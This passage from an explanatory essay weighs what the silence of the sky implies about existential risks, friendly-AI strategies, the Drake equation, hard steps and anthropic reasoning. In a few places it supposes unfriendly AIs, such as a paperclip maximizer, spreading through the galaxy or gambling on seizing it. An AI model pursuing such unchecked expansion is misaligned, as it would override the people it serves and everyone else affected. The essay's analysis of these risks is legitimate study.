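Here p is the chance, over a billion years, of a local catastrophe that the civilization could not survive without backups elsewhere. V is the value it places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the value of the resources needed to make the backups. Because c is so small, even a small risk could justify making them. Ivliev is answering Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that civilizations guided by rational AI would lose interest in galactic expansion if their main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees that such an AI might see no point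 in an empire, but doubts that every civilization would refuse to make backups. An unfriendly AI with a long-term goal would have much the same reason to protect that goal.

But Ivliev also expects the expansion to be hard to see, because the probes would be small, lie dormant for long periods and limit their own copying. Astronomers have searched infrared data from the WISE space telescope for galaxies giving off waste heat from vast industries and found no obvious cases. That is evidence against conspicuous expansion, but small, inactive probes could have escaped notice even in our own solar system. Ivliev's argument therefore makes it more likely that AIs spread, but less likely that we would have noticed.

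A paperclip maximizer would be easier to detect than a quiet friendly AI, which could help Miller and Felton's argument. Suppose every failure were visible but half of all successes were quiet. The probability of silence would then be 0.42 if the strategy works and 0.125 if it doesn't, so observing silence would raise the probability that the strategy works from 0.50 to 0.77. Silence improves the prospects of friendly AI in this way only if failed AIs are easier to see than successful ones.

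An AI might also hide for its own safety. A commenter on Lewis's essay compared the galaxy to a game with 100 players in separate rooms, one of whom is secretly the strongest. Each must either expand or hide. If the strongest expands, it wins a large prize and everyone else gets nothing. If it hides, everyone else who hid gets a small prize and those who expanded get nothing. A cautious civilization may prefer to hide. But the kind of AI that Miller and Felton describe, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible, would take a one-in-100 chance of winning a galaxy over the certainty of keeping one star, because the galaxy contains billions of times as much matter.

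### Expansion near the speed of light

We could also fail to see a runaway AI because it would reach us almost as soon as its light did. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* similarly argued that we can't conclude giant asteroids are harmless from the fact that none has wiped us out, because if one had, we would not be here to notice.

How much this matters depends on the speed of expansion. Suppose an AI began spreading T years ago at speed v. Its light has reached everything within a distance of cT, where c is now the speed of light, and the AI itself has reached everything within vT. We can see it and still be here only if our distance lies between the two. Volume grows with the cube of distance. So, if we ignore the expansion of space, the share of possible starting points whose light has reached us but whose AI has not is:

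1 − (v/c)³

The share is 99.9 percent at a tenth of the speed of light and 88 percent at half the speed of light, but only 3 percent at 99 percent of the speed of light. The objection therefore works only if AIs travel at very nearly the speed of light. The commenter who proposed it imagined probes at 99.9 percent of light speed, which would take only about 100 years longer than light to cross our galaxy. Nobody in the discussion knew how such a probe could slow down at its destination, and some doubted that it would survive collisions with interstellar matter.

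Another participant replied that even this speed would not resolve the Fermi paradox. If intelligent life were common and spread so fast, the first civilizations would soon have taken the places where later ones could have evolved. Nearly all civilizations that saw an empty sky would then have arisen much earlier in the universe's history than ours did. We evolved late, on a planet nobody had colonized, which is evidence against this kind of expansion even if we could not have seen the colonizers before they reached us.

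The first commenter answered that only civilizations not yet overrun can ask the question, and that nearly all of them would see an empty sky. But he admitted it was worrying that we find ourselves so late. Who is right depends partly on how we should reason from the fact that we exist.

If successful and failed AIs both spread at nearly the speed of light, we would be equally unlikely to see either, so seeing neither would leave our belief in the friendly AI strategy at 0.50. But we would also be less sure that nobody had tried the strategy, so the absence of visible AIs would be weaker evidence that other civilizations had found it too dangerous.

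## Whether there were earlier civilizations to learn from

The examples so far assume that three civilizations reached our stage before us. If none did, nobody has tried our strategies, so we can't learn anything about them from the silence.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that there were either three earlier civilizations or none, and that we think these equally likely. As before, the strategy has an even chance of working, and each civilization had an even chance of trying it. Take a strategy that fails silently. If it doesn't work, silence is certain. If it works, silence is certain when there were no earlier civilizations and has a probability of 1/8 when there were three, which averages 9/16. Bayes' rule then gives:

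P(works | silence) = (1/2 × 9/16) / (1/2 × 9/16 + 1/2 × 1) = 0.36

Our belief in the strategy falls from 0.50 to 0.36, whereas it fell to 0.11 when we were sure that others had come before us.

If the strategy fails visibly, our belief that it works stays at 0.50, but the probability that nobody came before us rises from 0.50 to 0.89. This is because three earlier civilizations would have left the sky silent only one time in eight.

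This can reverse the ranking of two strategies. In an earlier example, refuges started at 60 percent and friendly AI at 20 percent, and the silence lowered refuges to 16 percent, just below friendly AI. If the odds that there were any predecessors are even, and each civilization decides about the two strategies independently, refuges fall only to 58 percent. The absence of runaway AIs makes it likely that nobody came before us, and in that case nobody has tested refuges either.

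### How likely it is that we are alone

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that we should never have been confident that other civilizations exist. They start from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the share of habitable planets on which life begins and the average lifetime of a civilization. People usually enter one best guess for each factor, but Sandberg, Drexler and Ord enter a range of values, with a probability for each.

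They show the difference with a toy example. The chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, 21 percent of galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilizations because a minority of galaxies are very crowded.

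For the real factors, they first recombined other researchers' published guesses. They then made their own estimates, with by far the widest range for the origin of life. Its rate is uncertain by hundreds of orders of magnitude, because nobody knows which chemical steps it required or how much suitable material a young planet offers. Finally, they updated these estimates using several versions of the observation that we see no other civilizations.

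| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Other researchers' guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, and no civilization found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Their own ranges, and no galaxy found whose starlight a civilization has largely captured | 66% | 54% |
| Their own ranges, and no settlers have reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

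They also reject the pessimism that others draw from the silence. When a product of several factors is tiny, we should mostly attribute that to the factor we knew least about. Their median estimate for the share of habitable planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the observation, while their median for the lifetime of a civilization falls by no more than about half. So the silence is good evidence that life is rare but very weak evidence that we will soon die out. They note that this would change if we narrowed our uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, or became radically uncertain about whether civilizations make themselves detectable.

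We could be alone in the galaxy now, however, even if many civilizations came before us. The Drake equation counts only the civilizations that exist at one time. If civilizations last only 100 years and the average number in the galaxy at any moment is 0.001, we would almost certainly be alone, yet about 50,000 would have come and gone in the past five billion years. Miller and Felton's argument requires only that earlier civilizations existed, even if all of them have died out. But much of the probability that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord give to an empty galaxy comes from cases in which life hardly ever begins, and in those cases there would have been no earlier civilizations either.

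### How the answer depends on the prior

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, put the same question in terms of three quantities. N is the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, perhaps 10²², p is the chance that such a planet produces a civilization at our stage, and q is the chance that this civilization later becomes visible across the universe. We see no such civilizations, so Npq is probably not much more than 1, and pq must be tiny. The filter is early if p is tiny and late if q is.

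*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, by the astronomer David Kipping (2026), shows how tight this limit is. It models self-replicating probes that spread between galaxies and leave no room for new civilizations. If one galaxy in a million had ever launched probes at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would have been enough. So if every galaxy had produced one civilization at our stage, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of launching the slower probes, half the universe would already be filled.

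Verendel and Häggström wanted to test the claim by Hanson and Bostrom that finding life elsewhere would be bad news. They split p into r, the chance that simple life arises, and s, the chance that it then develops into a civilization like ours. They tried three priors, meaning probabilities assigned before the evidence comes in:

- Each of r, s and q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others.
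- Each is equally likely to have any order of magnitude between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1, again independently.
- All three are equal, and their common value is equally likely to have any of those orders of magnitude.

If r, s and q are independent, discovering simple life on another planet lowers the expected value of q, as Hanson and Bostrom said it would. The discovery raises the expected value of r, so s and q have to be smaller to explain the silence. But if the three values are assumed to be equal, the discovery raises the expected value of q. This prior reflects the idea that some universes may favour complexity at every level and others at none, so evidence that simple life starts easily is also evidence that the later steps are easy.

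The good news in the last case is very limited. If r, s and q are equal and N is 10²², the silence means that they are probably not much above one in 20 million. The expected value of q rises from about one in 5 billion to about one in 43 million, which still means almost certain failure. Verendel and Häggström consider this prior too extreme, though they show that a less rigid version can have the same effect. They advise treating every conclusion in this area as highly tentative, because we have too little data to outweigh the choice of prior. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's optimism also depends on a prior, since it follows from being much less certain about p than about q.

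### The dispute over hard steps

One traditional reason to think p is tiny comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) set out his reasoning before challenging it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's 10-billion-year life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, Carter would have expected us to appear sooner. It would be an odd coincidence if it usually took about as long as a star lasts, because biology and the burning of stars have little to do with each other. He concluded that it usually takes far longer, so that intelligence evolves before the star dies on only rare planets, and fairly late on most of those.

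Carter supposed that a few "hard steps" cause the delay. With n steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as tⁿ, so the successful planets finish, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the time available. That is halfway for one hard step and 80 percent of the way for four. Later researchers estimated that Earth will become uninhabitable one to two billion years from now, well before the Sun dies. We would then have arrived 70 to 80 percent of the way through, which fits more hard steps than the one or two Carter proposed.

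Mills and colleagues offer another explanation for the delay. Humans may not have been able to evolve until slow geological and biological changes had made Earth fit for complex life, for instance by adding oxygen to the air. If so, evolution might have moved quickly whenever conditions allowed.

They also question the common inference that a step was hard because it seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. Plants and algae, for example, got their photosynthetic structures from bacteria that their ancestors absorbed over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have learned of them.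 In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may have crowded out later ones or destroyed the conditions in which it arose. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, ended the kind of atmosphere in which life may have begun.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. A step that happened more than once on Earth might still be rare elsewhere, and they have not shown that life starts easily, which is where Sandberg, Drexler and Ord find most of the uncertainty. But if Mills and colleagues are right, p could be much larger than Carter thought, and predecessors would be more likely. Slow geology would not explain their absence, because some planets had a head start of more than 6 billion years on Earth. Kipping notes that the star Kepler-444 has rocky planets about 11 billion years old.

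Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend a version of the early filter with two great obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. These closely resemble the two that Carter first suggested. A cell reads its genes with molecular machinery that is itself built from instructions in the genes, so the code and the machinery had to develop together. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through this joint development. They present this as a conjecture and do not estimate how rarely life succeeds.

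### Counting observers

Bostrom and Carter both held that our own existence is no evidence that p is large. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports Whitmire's objection that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it arose. By that standard, life on Earth is evidence that life starts easily.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is another way to count our existence as evidence. Under SIA, we should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in our position that would exist if it were true. Katja Grace used it to argue for a late filter, with an example that Hanson describes in *Very Bad News*. There are three possible worlds, each with three planets. In the first world the filter comes before life, and in the second it comes between life and intelligence, so only one planet in each reaches our stage. In the third, the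 filter comes just before the colonization of space, so all three planets reach our stage. If we start by thinking the three worlds equally likely, SIA raises the probability of the third from 1/3 to 3/5, because it contains three of the five civilizations at our stage. If a million planets reached our stage in the third world and still only one in each of the others, its probability would be 99.9998 percent.

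SIA would therefore restore much of the force of Miller and Felton's argument. If it raised the probability of three earlier civilizations from 50 to 90 percent, our belief in the silently failing strategy would drop to 0.18 instead of 0.36. SIA favours many civilizations at our stage, which need not have come before us. But a universe with many now probably had many earlier too, unless civilizations have only recently begun to appear.

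Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, reach a similar result with a model of civilizations that spread between galaxies. They begin with extreme uncertainty about how often civilizations arise. If q, the fraction of civilizations that expand, is half as large, twice as many civilizations can arise before the expanding ones fill space, so SIA weights each value of q by 1/q. If we initially think q is equally likely to be one in two or one in 200, we should end up 99 percent sure that it is one in 200. The same adjustment applies separately to every danger that all civilizations must face, so we can't attribute the whole shift to something harmless, such as a lack of interest in space.

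Their model offers a partial test, because SIA also favours slow expansion, which leaves more room for civilizations like ours. Someone who began by thinking top speeds of 10 and 90 percent of light speed equally likely should become 99.9 percent sure of the lower one. If engineers found that very fast spacecraft were practical, that would be evidence against the model or SIA, and the pessimism about q would lose its support.

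There are other reasons to doubt SIA. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the case for it is flawed or inconclusive. SIA can also make us extremely confident about the universe from nothing more than our own existence. If one of two equally plausible theories implied a trillion times as many people like us, SIA would favour it by a trillion to one. A reader of *Very Bad News* says that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom largely dismissed Grace's conclusion because SIA, taken to its logical end, implies that we live in a computer simulation. A civilization that had spread through space could simulate vast numbers of people in our position, so SIA would favour a universe in which some civilization got past the filter. That undercuts the argument that almost none do.

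Rejecting SIA does not necessarily remove the pessimism. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, the group we count ourselves in. If that group contains only civilizations at our stage, the probability of Grace's late-filter world stays at 1/3. But suppose that it also includes space colonists, that one planet in each world eventually produces them, and that they outnumber the people of a civilization like ours a thousand to one. People at our stage are then a very small share of the group in every world, but that share is about three times as large in the late-filter world, so the probability of that world is almost 60 percent again.

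SSA also leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose that humanity will total either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, with even odds, and that we are among the first 100 billion. A random human has a one-in-two chance of being that early if the total is 200 billion, but only one in 2,000 if it is 200 trillion. The odds therefore become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total. SIA cancels this shift by first favouring the larger population 1,000 to 1. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, compared SIA, SSA and a third principle that usually agrees with SIA. She found that all three can raise our estimate of the chance of extinction, although the result under SSA depends on the reference class.

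### When two dangers are better than one

Lewis described a tension between a late filter and a dangerous unfriendly AI, so evidence for either danger is evidence against the other. Even so, Miller (2018) concludes in *When two existential risks are better than one* (*Foresight*) that strong evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic than strong evidence for only one.

Miller reaches this conclusion with Bayesian models in which at most one of the dangers is real. An example with invented numbers shows one way the conclusion can follow. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a late filter threatens us, a 10 percent chance that unfriendly AI threatens us, and an 80 percent chance that neither does. Suppose also that there is a 90 percent chance that our way of judging dangers is sound, meaning that it always detects a real danger and gives a false alarm about an unreal one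 1 time in 20. In the other 10 percent of cases, we are alarmists who find convincing evidence for every danger we examine.

If we find strong evidence for only one danger, we can't be alarmists, and the probability that the danger is real is 71 percent. If we find strong evidence for both, at least one must be a false alarm, and the most likely explanation is that we are alarmists, so the probability that either danger is real is only 26 percent. The probability falls only because we have some doubt about our own judgement. If we were certain that our method was sound, strong evidence for both would mean an 83 percent chance that one of them was real, which is higher than the 71 percent for a single alarm.

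Even if we trust our judgement, evidence that AI is dangerous can be good news for someone who already expects a late filter. Suppose we think there is a 75 percent chance of a late filter that we would almost certainly not survive, a 5 percent chance of a dangerous AI that we would have an even chance of controlling, and a 20 percent chance that we are safe from both. Our chance of survival is about 22 percent. If we then find evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is the danger as it is otherwise, the probability of the late filter falls to 52 percent and our chance of survival rises to 31 percent. Our chances improve because some of the probability moves from a danger we would almost certainly not survive to one we might. Evidence of a late filter would be much worse news for someone who had begun by fearing only AI.
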